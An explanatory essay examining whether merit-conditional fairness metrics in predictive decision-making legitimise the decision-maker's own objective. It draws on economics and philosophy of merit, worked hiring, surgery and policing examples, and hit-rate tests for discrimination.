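# Do merit-based fairness metrics legitimise the decision-maker's own norms?

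## How a predictive decision is made and tested for fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, courts to choose which defendants to release before trial, and employers to choose whom to hire. The field grew quickly after 2016. That year, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, a criminal risk score, disagreed over whether the score was unfair to Black defendants. Researchers have since defined many fairness metrics, which are formulas for checking whether a set of decisions treats two groups differently in some respect.

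Most of the best-known metrics compare people of equal "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, for example productivity for an employer or repayment for a bank. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2021) object that anyone who applies such a metric has already accepted the decision-maker's goal as a moral standard. A single employer with two groups of applicants is enough to introduce the notation their argument needs.

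### Merit, decision and outcome

Three quantities in the set-up are easy to confuse. Merit, M, is what the decision-maker cares about; for an employer, it is the money a worker would bring in. The treatment, W, is the decision itself, which equals 1 if the employer hires the applicant and 0 if not. The outcome, Y, is what the applicant (the decision subject) cares about, such as an income. In a bail hearing, M might be whether the defendant goes on to commit another crime, W whether the judge grants release, and Y the number of days the defendant spends in jail.

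When the employer has to decide, M still lies in the future. What the employer does have is a list of features, X, such as schooling, work history and test scores, together with records of how earlier workers with various features turned out. From these it estimates

m(x) = E[M | X = x]

where E[ · | · ] stands for the average among people who meet the condition after the bar. So m(x) is the average merit of people whose features are x. In practice the employer also needs some recorded variable to stand in for M, the prediction target, which may be a supervisor's rating where the real interest is productivity. Kasy and Abebe set the problems of estimation aside at first and assume that the decision-maker knows m exactly.

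Each hire costs c, the wage. Hiring someone with features x therefore gains the employer m(x) − c on average, and an employer who wants the largest possible value of E[W · (M − c)], its expected profit, hires everyone for whom that difference is positive:

W = 1 if m(x) > c, and W = 0 otherwise.

Suppose applicants with a certain degree and five years' experience bring in 900 a week on average, and the weekly wage is 800. The employer hires all of them, including those who will bring in only 500. It rejects everyone in a category that averages 700, including some who would have brought in 1,000. The employer will make both kinds of mistake as long as the features do not fully predict how much each applicant would bring in.

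*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy 2024), a later review of the field, applies the same rule beyond hiring, to a bank that predicts repayment, a judge who predicts further police encounters, a university that predicts grades and a medical provider that predicts chronic illness. The meaning of c varies between these cases. For a university, c is what it gives up by filling one of its limited places, rather than a wage. Where M has only two values, c also reflects how bad the decision-maker thinks each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows that the best cutoff is a probability of one half when the two mistakes are equally bad. The cutoff is higher if wrongly accepting someone is much worse than wrongly refusing someone. The decision-maker therefore supplies both the quantity to predict and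 the cutoff.

It also helps to separate the prediction from the decision. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) locates fairness and unfairness in the decision, because an estimate affects nobody until someone decides how to use it. In criminal justice, for example, some courts respond to a high risk score with a harsher penalty, while others, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, use scores to direct people to programmes meant to reduce their risk. The same score can therefore lead to a much better outcome for a defendant in the second kind of court.

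Nor does equal treatment guarantee equal outcomes, since W is not Y. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the field's definitions, compare two people who are refused loans of similar size, one for an education and the other for a vacation home. The bank has made the same decision twice, with very different effects on the two lives. (Readers who go on to the technical papers should know that the letters move around. Computer scientists usually write Y for the quantity to predict, which is M here.)

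### One employer, two groups

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. A productive applicant has merit M = 1 and an unproductive one has M = 0. In group 0, 60 applicants are productive, and in group 1, 30 are. The cost c is between 0 and 1, so a productive worker is worth the wage and an unproductive one is not. Suppose also that the features reveal perfectly who is productive, so m(x) = M for everyone. No real employer is in this position, but the assumption sets aside disputes about bad data and inaccurate prediction. The employer hires exactly the productive applicants, 60 from group 0 and 30 from group 1.

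Unequal schools or earlier discrimination could have produced the gap between the groups, and none of the formulas below includes a term for its cause.

Deleting A from the features generally does not rule out discrimination when the data is rich, because many harmless-looking features are each slightly correlated with group membership, and together they can identify it quite accurately. The textbook chapter gives the example of a program that can infer gender from browsing history. In the example here, deletion would change nothing, since the employer looks only at productivity. Researchers therefore check the decisions themselves. Most of the checks apply the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the maxim does not specify which similarities matter. The metrics below differ on this point.

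### Four ways to compare

Under *predictive parity*, the people selected from each group have the same average merit:

E[M | W = 1, A = 0] = E[M | W = 1, A = 1].

An auditor looks only at the people the employer hired and compares the two groups' average productivity. In the example, everyone hired is productive, so the average is 1 in both groups and the employer passes.

*Error-rate balance* reverses the order. The auditor begins with people of equal merit and compares their chances of selection:

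E[W | M = m, A = 0] = E[W | M = m, A = 1], for every value m.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a fairness condition called "equalized odds". Under this condition, productive applicants must have the same chance of a job whichever group they belong to, and so must unproductive applicants. A weaker version, "equal opportunity", covers only productive applicants (M = 1). The employer in the example passes both, because it hires every productive applicant and no unproductive ones.

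According to Mitchell and colleagues, predictive parity reflects the decision-maker's viewpoint because it groups people by the decision, while error-rate balance comes closer to the viewpoint of the people being assessed because it groups them by how they actually turn out. An innocent defendant, for example, wants to know how often courts detain innocent people like him. The distinction is fair but limited, because both formulas use the decision-maker's M.

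*Demographic parity* leaves merit out. The share selected must be the same in each group:

E[W | A = 0] = E[W | A = 1].

Here the employer fails, with 60% against 30%.

Two other employers facing the same 200 applicants show what each formula can detect. One is prejudiced against group 1 and hires all 60 productive applicants from group 0 but only 15 of the 30 from group 1. The other wants equal numbers of recruits from both groups and hires 60 from each, so 30 of its recruits from group 1 are unproductive.

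| Result in group 0 / group 1 | Hires exactly the productive | Prejudiced against group 1 | Hires equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive share of those hired (predictive parity) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50% |
| Share of productive applicants hired (error-rate balance) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Share of unproductive applicants hired (error-rate balance) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 43% |
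| Share of all applicants hired (demographic parity) | 60% / 30% | 60% / 15% | 60% / 60% |

The prejudiced employer passes predictive parity. Everyone it hires is productive, and the formula contains nothing about the people it turned away. An auditor can repair this by making the same comparison among the rejected, which Kasy and Abebe mention as a possible addition: none of the 40 people rejected from group 0 was productive, against 15 of the 85 rejected from group 1, or about 18%. Error-rate balance exposes the prejudice without any such repair. The employer who hires equal numbers passes only demographic parity. Both merit-conditional metrics count its extra recruits from group 1 as a fault, whatever reason it had for hiring them. (When prediction is imperfect and the groups differ in average merit, predictive parity and error-rate balance also conflict with each other, a result that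 Chouldechova proved.)

Opinions on demographic parity differ in the same way. Hardt and colleagues consider it seriously flawed, partly because a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, as long as it chose the same percentage of each. Mitchell and colleagues list reasons to want it anyway. The record of M may be less accurate for one group, or the link between group and merit may itself be unjust, even when the data describe it correctly. Chouldechova finds the metric well suited to jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

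*Individual fairness* does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a measure of distance, d, which expresses how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and they let the treatment of two people differ by no more than that distance. For a yes-or-no decision, with w(x) for the chance that a person with features x is selected, the condition is

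|w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), for every pair of people.

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. A bank that is certain to approve one of them must give the other at least a 90% chance, by lottery if necessary.

Whether this condition refers to merit depends on who sets the distance. Kasy and Abebe class individual fairness as a merit-based notion, which is right when d measures difference in M. If d is 0 between equally productive applicants and 1 otherwise, the employer in the example passes. But Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator or civil rights organisation, rather than the decision-maker, would typically set the distance, and they wanted it open to public discussion. A regulator might rank applicants within each group from most to least promising and treat those with the same rank as alike. The employer would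 then fail at every rank from 31 to 60, where it hires the applicant from group 0 and rejects the one from group 1. So the objection to merit-based metrics applies to individual fairness only under some choices of d.

### The question

The employer who hires exactly the productive applicants makes no mistakes, holds no prejudice and passes both merit-conditional metrics. Hardt and colleagues write that such a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Yet one group gets jobs at twice the rate of the other, and what makes this acceptable is productivity, a criterion the employer chose. The choice matters more once "productive" is given a specific meaning. Kasy imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likelier to have children and the other to be caring for elderly relatives,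 which might leave them less available outside regular hours. An economist called to testify finds no discrimination, since the algorithm is maximising profit as intended. This leaves open who decided that employees must add equally to profit to deserve equal treatment.

Kasy and Abebe criticise the leading fairness metrics on three grounds. First, the metrics legitimise inequality that can be justified by merit, and since merit means contribution to the decision-maker's objective, they reinforce the status quo. Second, they cover only treatment within the algorithm, so a decision that makes up for a disadvantage elsewhere in people's lives can count as unfair even if it makes society more equal. Third, they compare groups with each other and so omit inequality within a group, such as the gap between the 30 members of group 1 who have a job and the 70 who do not. Kasy and Abebe propose examining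 how an algorithm affects inequality across the whole population and asking who gets to choose its objective.

Part of this was already common ground. Mitchell and colleagues, who are not hostile to fairness metrics, write that someone who rejects the overall goal of a model will not find the model acceptable, whichever mathematical definitions of fairness it satisfies. On that reading, passing a test means that the model is fair given its goal, and a careful user remembers that condition. The accusation that the metrics *legitimise* the goal is stronger, because it implies that people forget the condition and come to accept the employer's 60 and 30 because the model passed the test.

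## What counts as merit

If merit means adding to profit, the employer who hires 60 people from one group and 30 from the other can truthfully claim to have hired on merit. Many people will take that claim to mean something more, perhaps that the firm chose whoever was best at the job, or that the people it chose had earned their places. Either of these can be false even when the claim about profit is true.

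### Three senses of the word

In the fairness formulas, merit means *contribution* to the decision-maker's objective. Anything that furthers the objective counts, even if it has nothing to do with the person's skill. *Qualification* is narrower and covers only the ability to do the role's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* relies on this sense when it defines formal equality of opportunity, which requires that positions be open to everyone and offered to whoever is most qualified "according to appropriate criteria". *Desert* is a moral claim. An applicant who deserves the job ought to have it, and an employer who passes her over does her an injustice.

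The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) illustrates desert with a race in which blonde runners get a ten-second head start. A blonde runner finishes just ahead of a brunette and wins the medal under the rules. But the brunette ran faster, so a believer in desert will conclude that the brunette ought to have the medal and the organisers ought to change the rules. Desert therefore provides a standard for criticising an institution, which M can't do because the institution sets it. If the organisers' objective were to have blonde winners, the blonde runner would have the higher M.

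Neither predictive parity nor error-rate balance accounts for effort or for whether the criteria suit the job. When M is profit, error-rate balance tests whether equally profitable applicants had the same chance of a job. Few people would mistake that for a statement about justice. Replacing "profitable" with "deserving" would make it one, but the metric does not test whether equally deserving applicants had the same chance.

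The critics are partly responsible for the word "merit", since computer scientists usually call M an outcome or a target. But the field has used moral terms too. Hardt and colleagues called one of their conditions "equal opportunity", although it takes the criterion as given and the philosophical definition requires the criterion to be appropriate. Kasy concludes that such notions of fairness amount to "rationalizations of unequal treatment", which is a fair description when people read a result about contribution as a result about what someone deserves.

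### Merit depends on a goal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Merit and Justice* (2000) that the practice of rewarding merit is "essentially underdefined", because judging an action's merit requires some idea of what it should achieve, which depends on what a good society would be like. A society that dislikes inequality could therefore count an action's effect on inequality as part of its merit. A person's merit derives from the merit of their actions.

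Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, accepts the criticism and tries to answer it by stating the goal explicitly. Durlauf distinguishes retrospective merit, which rewards people's past achievements or existing abilities, from prospective merit, which is the contribution they would make to a specified objective. M is prospective, but Durlauf imagines a planner acting for society, whereas M belongs to whichever firm, court or university is deciding.

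Durlauf's simplest model has two students, one strong and one weak, and two colleges, one better than the other. Each college has one place. A student's skill at graduation, f(e, c), rises with the student's initial skill, e, and with the quality of the college, c. Suppose the strong student would graduate with a skill of 95 from the better college and 90 from the other, and the weak student with 75 and 60. A planner who wants to produce the single most outstanding graduate sends the strong student to the better college. A planner who wants the weaker student to do as well as possible sends the weak one. If the aim is the highest total, the strong student should get the better place only if

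f(strong, better) − f(strong, other) > f(weak, better) − f(weak, other).

Here the strong student gains 5 points from the better college and the weak student gains 15, so the weak student gets the place and the total is 165 instead of 155. If the strong student gained 20, the strong student would get the place. As Durlauf notes, economists have little evidence on which pattern holds in real colleges, so a planner with this aim may not know which applicant has more merit.

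The two students' records and abilities stay the same throughout, so their ranking changes only because the goal does. If the model is extended to several stages of schooling, sending the stronger pupils to the better school every time can be the most efficient choice at each stage and still lower the final total, because some pupils reach college with very little skill. An institution that selects for contribution at its own stage may therefore work against the goal that the whole system is supposed to serve.

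### The claim that the best-qualified deserve the job

Sen's point is hard to dispute where merit means contribution, but more controversial where it means desert. Mulligan (2018) argues in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* that justice consists in giving people what they deserve. A society does this by first giving everyone an equal opportunity to develop their abilities and then judging people strictly on their qualifications. Under those conditions, the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, even if hiring someone else would have better consequences.

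Mulligan supports this with an analogy to punishment. A sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot may save lives, but the man does not deserve prison, because what he deserves depends on what he did. Similarly, an applicant's claim to a job depends on facts about that applicant, and an employer cannot defeat it by pointing to the effect on other people's performance. In *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, Mulligan distinguishes this argument about justice from one about efficiency, which is that a factory owner will generally make the most money by hiring the person best at making the product. Because the two arguments usually favour the same applicant, it is easy to mistake a finding about profit for one about desert.

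On this theory, employers have some freedom to define qualification. The fellows of a college may prefer a master who can raise money to one who does research, but the owners of a bank may not make racial purity a qualification. Mulligan proposes that employers use only characteristics that all reasonable people familiar with the work regard as relevant. The rule will exclude some real qualifications, which Mulligan accepts because employers have more often erred by counting too many characteristics than too few.

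Mulligan's baseball example is not a complete reply to Sen. Mulligan holds that once a team wants a third baseman, there is no dispute about which traits matter, but the rules of baseball settle most of that. Durlauf similarly allows that past performance is all one needs to decide who merits the title of world chess champion. Nothing comparable settles what a bank manager or a professor is for, and Mulligan leaves the weight of each qualification to the employer. People who disagree about the purpose of a university will still disagree about who is best qualified to teach or study there.

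The condition of equal opportunity matters even more for fairness metrics. In 2003, firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took a promotion exam. Of the nineteen who qualified, seventeen were white, two were Hispanic and none was African American. The city refused to certify the results, the successful candidates sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Mulligan believes that the successful candidates deserved promotion if the exam was fair and everyone had the same opportunity to prepare. But if the Black firefighters had been burdened with extra duties while their white colleagues had time to study, the white firefighters would have been better qualified and still not have deserved the posts.

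The same reasoning applies to the employer with 60 and 30 recruits, which passes both merit-conditional metrics even if unequal schools produced the gap. Mulligan's theory requires roughly equal health care, education and social support for every child before anyone can deserve a job by being the best at it. So even a defender of meritocracy has no reason to conclude from a pass that the people hired deserved their jobs. At most, the pass is relevant to the second of Mulligan's two steps, and only if M measures qualification well.

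Other philosophers reject the idea of desert that Mulligan relies on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that people owe their abilities to family and social circumstances or to natural luck, which undermines any claim to deserve what those abilities bring. Sugden (2022) criticises the political philosopher Michael Sandel for wanting an economy in which rewards match people's "true merits", an idea Sugden finds deeply incoherent. If either is right, an employer may still have good reasons to hire the most productive applicants, but those reasons don't include a moral ranking of the applicants.

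### Doubts about neutral measures

Even if qualification is the right standard, someone has to measure it. Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that selection by merit needs measures of individual performance that do not depend on the evaluator's values or culture, and that most jobs do not allow them. The duties are too varied to fit on one scale. People work together, so it is difficult to separate what each has contributed, and the managers who assess the work often do not know it well. Evaluators then rely on credentials, tests and personal impressions, which tend to favour people who resemble those already in the job. (In some experiments, evaluators even changed the criteria to suit the candidate they preferred.)

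Selection by merit can also exclude people whose abilities are unusual. *Practical Ethics and the Principle of Merit* draws on Young's work to criticise the philosopher Brian Barry, who holds that the merit principle allows people to compete for positions. The paper objects that a person with autism may not have ready access to skills that others use easily. An interview that rewards fluent conversation will put such a person at a disadvantage, even if the job involves very little conversation.

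Sturm and Guinier make a related complaint about selection in the United States, which relies on scores from paper-and-pencil tests. They consider this measure fundamentally unfair and think supporters of affirmative action have spent too long defending exceptions to it. Mulligan's answer to such criticism is that anyone who objects that a test measures the wrong thing wants the employer to recognise merit more accurately, as did the New Haven firefighters who described the questions as outdated or irrelevant to their work. This answer is convincing where a better test exists, but less convincing against Young, who doubts that a neutral measure is available for most jobs.

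In *Merit and meritocracy*, an essay first published in 1978, Norman Daniels (1996) raises a difficulty that would remain even with perfect measurement. He asks whether being the most capable person gives someone a claim to a job, and separately whether it gives them a claim to the larger rewards that go with the job. Mulligan quotes an example from the essay in which Jack and Jill both want job A more than job B, and Jill is better at both. Suppose Jill would produce 10 in job A and 9 in job B, while Jack would produce 8 and 4. With Jill in A and Jack in B, the total is 14. If they swap, it is 17. Assigning jobs to maximise total productivity therefore gives job A to Jack, even though Jill is better at it.

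Mulligan rejects the principle because it is based on future output and ignores what Jill deserves, and Daniels agrees that it does not track desert. The example creates a technical problem for the metrics as well as a moral one. They give each applicant a value of M and compare people whose values are equal, but how much Jill adds to the firm by taking job A depends on who would otherwise do job B. The metrics also do not cover rewards. An employer could choose perfectly between Jack and Jill and still owe both of them an explanation of why one job pays three times as much as the other.

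### Care duties and university places

In Kasy's promotion example, two employees, Lakisha and Jamal, are denied promotions because of predictions about children and elderly relatives, based on historical data. If the predictions are accurate and the company profits when its managers work late, Lakisha and Jamal do have lower expected M, and the economist who finds no discrimination is right about their contribution.

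Whether they are less *qualified* depends on the job. Some posts require someone to answer emergencies at night, while in others late hours are merely convenient for the firm. Under Mulligan's rule, the company could count care duties against the two only if every reasonable person who knew the work thought them relevant, which is unlikely for most management posts. A decision that passes a merit-conditional metric would therefore probably be wrong under a theory meant to defend merit.

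The company also does not know that Lakisha or Jamal will be unavailable. It knows how often people with similar features have been. Mulligan gives a standard formula for such an estimate. If θ is the score on an applicant's CV, μ the average qualification in the applicant's group, and γ a number from 0 to 1 for how reliable the CV is, then the applicant's expected qualification is

(1 − γ)μ + γθ.

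Suppose two applicants both score 80 and come from groups that each average 50. If the CV has a reliability of 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other, the employer should expect qualifications of 74 and 65. The second estimate is 9 points lower because the employer finds CVs from that applicant's group harder to read. Mulligan accepts the use of proxies, since employers cannot avoid them, provided that employers choose the most accurate ones and give them no more weight than they deserve. Still, although the company could have asked Lakisha herself, her low score depends partly on facts about other people, which is an odd basis for deciding what she deserves.

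Kasy pairs this with a university that admits students on predicted grades and applies different cutoffs to different demographic groups, which partly corrects for the low number of minority students. John, a rejected White applicant, complains. An auditor concludes that the algorithm is biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

The auditor has assumed that the university's only goal is high grades. If it also wants to train doctors for communities that have too few, an applicant's background may add to their contribution. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once concluded that, if black skin would enable a doctor to do a particular medical job better, it was to that extent "merit". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin later withdrew the word but kept the argument for the policy. A tall student can do more for a university's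 basketball team, but nobody thinks height a virtue. Dworkin's change of wording illustrates how far contribution can be from what people ordinarily mean by merit.

Grades can also stand for different goals. Predicted grades measure how well a student will do at the university, while Durlauf's planner, who maximises total skill, would want to know how much the university adds to the student's skill. John could have the higher predicted grades but gain less. On the desert view, university admission is harder to judge than hiring. Mulligan opposes preferential selection for graduate school, but suggests that if people need a degree to compete for jobs at all, college may be part of the equal opportunity that must come before any competition on merit. John's complaint would then be considerably weaker.

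### Prejudiced customers

Contribution differs most from the other two senses when other people's prejudice affects how much a worker brings in. Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, describes a shoe-shop owner who must choose between a white and a Black applicant. The owner is not prejudiced, but most of the customers are, and the Black applicant would sell fewer shoes. Philosophers call the ability to produce the right response in customers or colleagues a "reaction qualification". Friendliness is a plausible example for a salesperson. If race can be another, the owner who hires the white applicant has hired on merit.

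If customers avoided Black sales staff, an algorithm that predicted sales perfectly would give Black applicants lower scores. A chain of shops that hired on those scores would satisfy predictive parity and error-rate balance. The auditor would then be judging the shops by a standard that includes customers' prejudice.

Wisniewska objects that people can serve an employer's ends without doing the job well. A skilled blackmailer might sell many shoes, but that does not make the blackmailer a better-qualified salesperson. Andrew Mason, another philosopher, argues that employers should disregard customers' reactions when there are weighty moral reasons to do so, for example when the reactions deny some applicants equal moral status or when taking those reactions into account would deepen an existing disadvantage. Wisniewska prefers a test of fair procedure, which requires that applicants can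 foresee the criterion from a widely shared understanding of the job and that its use does not violate the community's norms against discrimination.

The two approaches disagree about a record label that signs the more conventionally attractive of two equally talented singers. Mason's principles would probably forbid this choice. Wisniewska allows it, without approving of it, because people widely understand looks to be part of a pop singer's job and there is no settled norm against selecting for them. If the local idea of beauty favoured white singers, her second condition would rule the choice out.

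This definition of qualification relies on the surrounding society's norms rather than the employer's word. Wisniewska acknowledges that the test is meant for societies that already have some commitment against discrimination, and that it can approve criteria a more just society would abandon. The philosophers agree, however, about the shoe shop, where the owner's choice counts as merit only if merit is contribution to sales. Mason and Wisniewska would both have the owner ignore the customers' prejudice, and Mulligan holds that a better-qualified Black applicant's claim takes priority over the firm's profits.

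### Two ways to rank surgeons

So far the decision-maker's objective has mostly been profit. A hospital with ten surgeons from each of two groups might instead want to promote the best of them. It could rank them by the revenue they bring in or by how many of their patients survive, after allowing for how ill the patients were.

Suppose three surgeons in group 0 have both high revenue and good survival rates, three have only high revenue, one has only good survival rates, and three have neither. In group 1, two have both, one has only high revenue, five have only good survival rates, and two have neither.

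| Result in group 0 / group 1 | Hospital promotes by revenue | Hospital promotes by survival |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons promoted | 6 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Share of high-revenue surgeons promoted | 100% / 100% | 50% / 67% |
| Share of surgeons with good survival rates promoted | 75% / 29% | 100% / 100% |

Either policy satisfies error-rate balance if the auditor uses the hospital's own measure of merit, and fails if the auditor uses the other measure. But almost anyone can accept patients' survival as a reason to prefer one surgeon to another, including the surgeons who lose, since they and their families will be patients too. Revenue is harder to defend to a surgeon who treats poorer patients. The hospital might reply that it needs the money to stay open, but then it is again appealing to patients' interests, and it should be able to show that the extra revenue benefits them.

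A metric built on a defensible objective adopts a defensible norm. Kasy and Abebe complain that merit-conditional metrics reinforce the decision-maker's values. This is true of the hospital that promotes by survival, but it is a weak criticism there because most people share that value. It is much more serious for the company that penalises care duties or the shop that profits from its customers' racism. The university falls between these cases, since good grades are worth having but are only one of the things a university is for.

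A hospital can be right to promote surgeons by patient survival whether or not they deserve the post, because the reason for promoting them is patients' need for the best available surgeon. If poor schools kept people in one group from ever becoming surgeons, those people would still have a legitimate grievance. Survival rates would also not justify any particular difference in pay between surgeons who are promoted and those who are not. And because a hospital can pass the same test with either objective, passing it does not by itself show whether patients and surgeons would accept the hospital's norm.

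## Why a profit-maximising decision can count as fair

In Kasy's promotion example, the economist clears the company because its algorithm maximises profit. That reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's 1950s theory of discrimination, in which an employer discriminates by giving up profit to avoid certain people. Economists later turned the theory into statistical tests for biased lending and policing, and one of those tests has the same formula as predictive parity.

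### Prejudice as a cost to the employer

Economists before Becker commonly assumed that employers care only about their workers' productivity. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, recalls adding a "discrimination coefficient", which expresses how strongly a person dislikes dealing with some group. Suppose a worker from group 1 would bring in 900 a week for a wage of 800, but the employer acts as though hiring from that group cost an extra 150. The employer turns the worker away and forgoes 100 a week in profit. Becker measures a firm's discrimination by the profit it forgoes in this way.

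Taste-based discrimination occurs when an employer gives up profit to avoid a group it dislikes. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. In this theory, the employer treats groups differently because group membership helps it predict who will be productive, which involves neither dislike nor giving up profit.

Judging by Becker's lecture, Kasy goes too far in accusing him of having "equated competitive market outcomes to fairness by definition". Becker counts workers, customers, schools and governments among those who discriminate, and thinks workers and customers matter far more than employers. He rejects the common impression that his theory predicts discrimination will disappear in the long run. He also accepts that a belief in a group's low productivity can be self-fulfilling, because it discourages members of the group from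 investing in education and skills.

The measure for firms does have the weakness Kasy describes, however. The owner of the shoe shop with prejudiced customers gives up no profit by hiring the white applicant, so by this measure only the customers discriminate. This weakness matters more when firms use prediction software. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that a statistical system will not show taste-based discrimination unless someone programs prejudice into it. If discrimination meant only the taste-based kind, a firm that followed a prediction of profit would almost automatically be cleared of it.

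### The hit-rate test

Researchers can rarely observe the profit a firm forfeited. Becker therefore proposed comparing the profits on loans that banks did make. A bank that dislikes minority applicants will turn down those who would be only slightly profitable, while accepting white applicants who are no more profitable. The minority applicants it accepts should then be more profitable on average. If M is the profit from a loan, a bank without prejudice should satisfy predictive parity, with the same average M among borrowers from each group.

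Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this idea to the police. Here M is 1 if a driver is carrying drugs, W is 1 if an officer searches the car, and the hit rate is the share of searches that find drugs. Because a search is a burden, a low hit rate for one group, rather than a high one, suggests that officers search its members on weaker suspicion.

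Their data covered 1,582 searches on the I-95 highway in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched, although a study for the American Civil Liberties Union had put their share of motorists on the road at 18%. The police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the searches were consistent with an absence of prejudice against Black drivers. For Hispanic drivers the hit rate was only 11%, which did suggest prejudice, though the sample contained just 97 of them. (The police kept these records as part of a settlement in a discrimination lawsuit, so they may have behaved differently before.)

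Their model explains how search rates can differ so much while hit rates do not. Officers search a type of driver if the chance of finding drugs is at least as large as the cost of a search, t. Drivers weigh the gain from carrying drugs undetected, u, against the penalty if an officer catches them, j. A driver who faces a search with probability γ expects to gain

(1 − γ)u − γj

from carrying drugs. If this is positive, more drivers carry drugs and the police search them more. If it is negative, drivers stop carrying and the police lose interest. The two sides settle where γ = u/(u + j) and the share of drivers with drugs is t.

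Suppose u is 1 in both groups, but the penalty j is 4 in the first group and 9 in the second, perhaps because drivers in the second have more to lose from a conviction. The police will search 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. If t is 0.3, then 30% of the drivers they search in each group will have drugs, so the police pass the hit-rate test. Yet an innocent driver from the first group is twice as likely to be searched as one from the second, a difference that error-rate balance would show.

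Knowles and colleagues define a fair outcome as one in which drivers who differ only in race have the same chance of being searched. They acknowledge that statistical discrimination is unfair by this definition, even when it is an efficient way to catch smugglers. They designed their test for the narrower purpose of revealing officers' motives, whereas predictive parity serves as a general fairness metric. The test's result also depends on what officers are trying to achieve. If the police had valued only large drug finds, the same analysis would have suggested bias against white drivers.

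### Average and marginal merit

The hit rate is flawed even as a test of motive. A prejudiced decision-maker sets different cutoffs for different groups, so the evidence of prejudice is among the people who only just qualify. But the hit rate averages over everyone selected, including people far from the cutoff. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example with two easily distinguishable types of driver in each racial group. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time with white drivers and 50% with Black drivers, so the hit-rate test wrongly indicates prejudice against Black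 drivers.

The test can also miss real prejudice. Suppose officers search white drivers only if the chance of finding contraband is above 50%, but search Black drivers if it is above 10%. Some white drivers have a 60% chance and the rest have a 20% chance, so officers search only the first group. Two thirds of Black drivers have an 80% chance and one third have a 20% chance, so officers search them all. The hit rate is 60% for both races, even though officers search drivers with a 20% chance only if they are Black.

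In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures are compatible with cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, which would discriminate against red drivers, but equally with cutoffs of 30% and 25%, which would discriminate against blue drivers. The second case arises when it is easier to tell guilty from innocent among blue drivers.

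In the model by Knowles and colleagues the problem does not occur, because drivers adjust their behaviour until every type is equally likely to be carrying drugs, so the average likelihood equals the likelihood at the margin. But this requires drivers to know how likely the police are to search them. In a reply also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross allowed for offences of differing severity and for the fact that the police often do not see potential offenders. They then found the Maryland data consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice.

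Simoiu and colleagues developed an alternative, the threshold test, which estimates the cutoffs themselves, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) uses the same method on data from across the United States. The test requires assumptions about how suspicion is distributed among drivers, because a single police department's search and hit rates are not enough to determine its cutoffs.

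*Testing discrimination in practice* calls it a logical fallacy to infer different cutoffs from different hit rates, but also says averages can be useful. Testing only applicants at the cutoff takes the distribution of applicants as given, whereas a gap in averages may lead a researcher to ask why so many people in one group are far from the cutoff. The cause may be an injustice that occurred long before the decision.

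### What perfect prediction guarantees

Kasy and Abebe know that the average and the margin can come apart, and they make their central claim for a case in which they do not. Their Observation 1 has three conditions:

1. The decision-maker can predict merit perfectly, so m(X) = M.
2. It maximises its objective without any constraint, so W = 1 if m(X) > c and W = 0 otherwise.
3. Merit and treatment each have only two values, 0 and 1.

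Under these conditions the decisions satisfy predictive parity. The proof takes only a few lines. By the first two conditions, W = 1 exactly when M > c. If the cost c lies between 0 and 1, M exceeds it exactly when M = 1, so W = M. Therefore, for either group a that contains anyone productive,

E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | M = 1, A = a] = 1.

The average is 1 in both groups, so the difference between them is zero.

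The proof does not depend on what M stands for or on the number of productive people in each group, so an employer with 60 productive applicants in one group and only one in the other would still satisfy predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe infer that the metric has limited "critical potential", since a decision-maker can fail it only through prejudice, badly measured merit or imperfect prediction, and not through an unjust objective.

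Error-rate balance gives the same result in a more general form. If the employer knows M and hires whenever M > c, everyone with the same M receives the same decision, regardless of group. This remains true when merit has many values.

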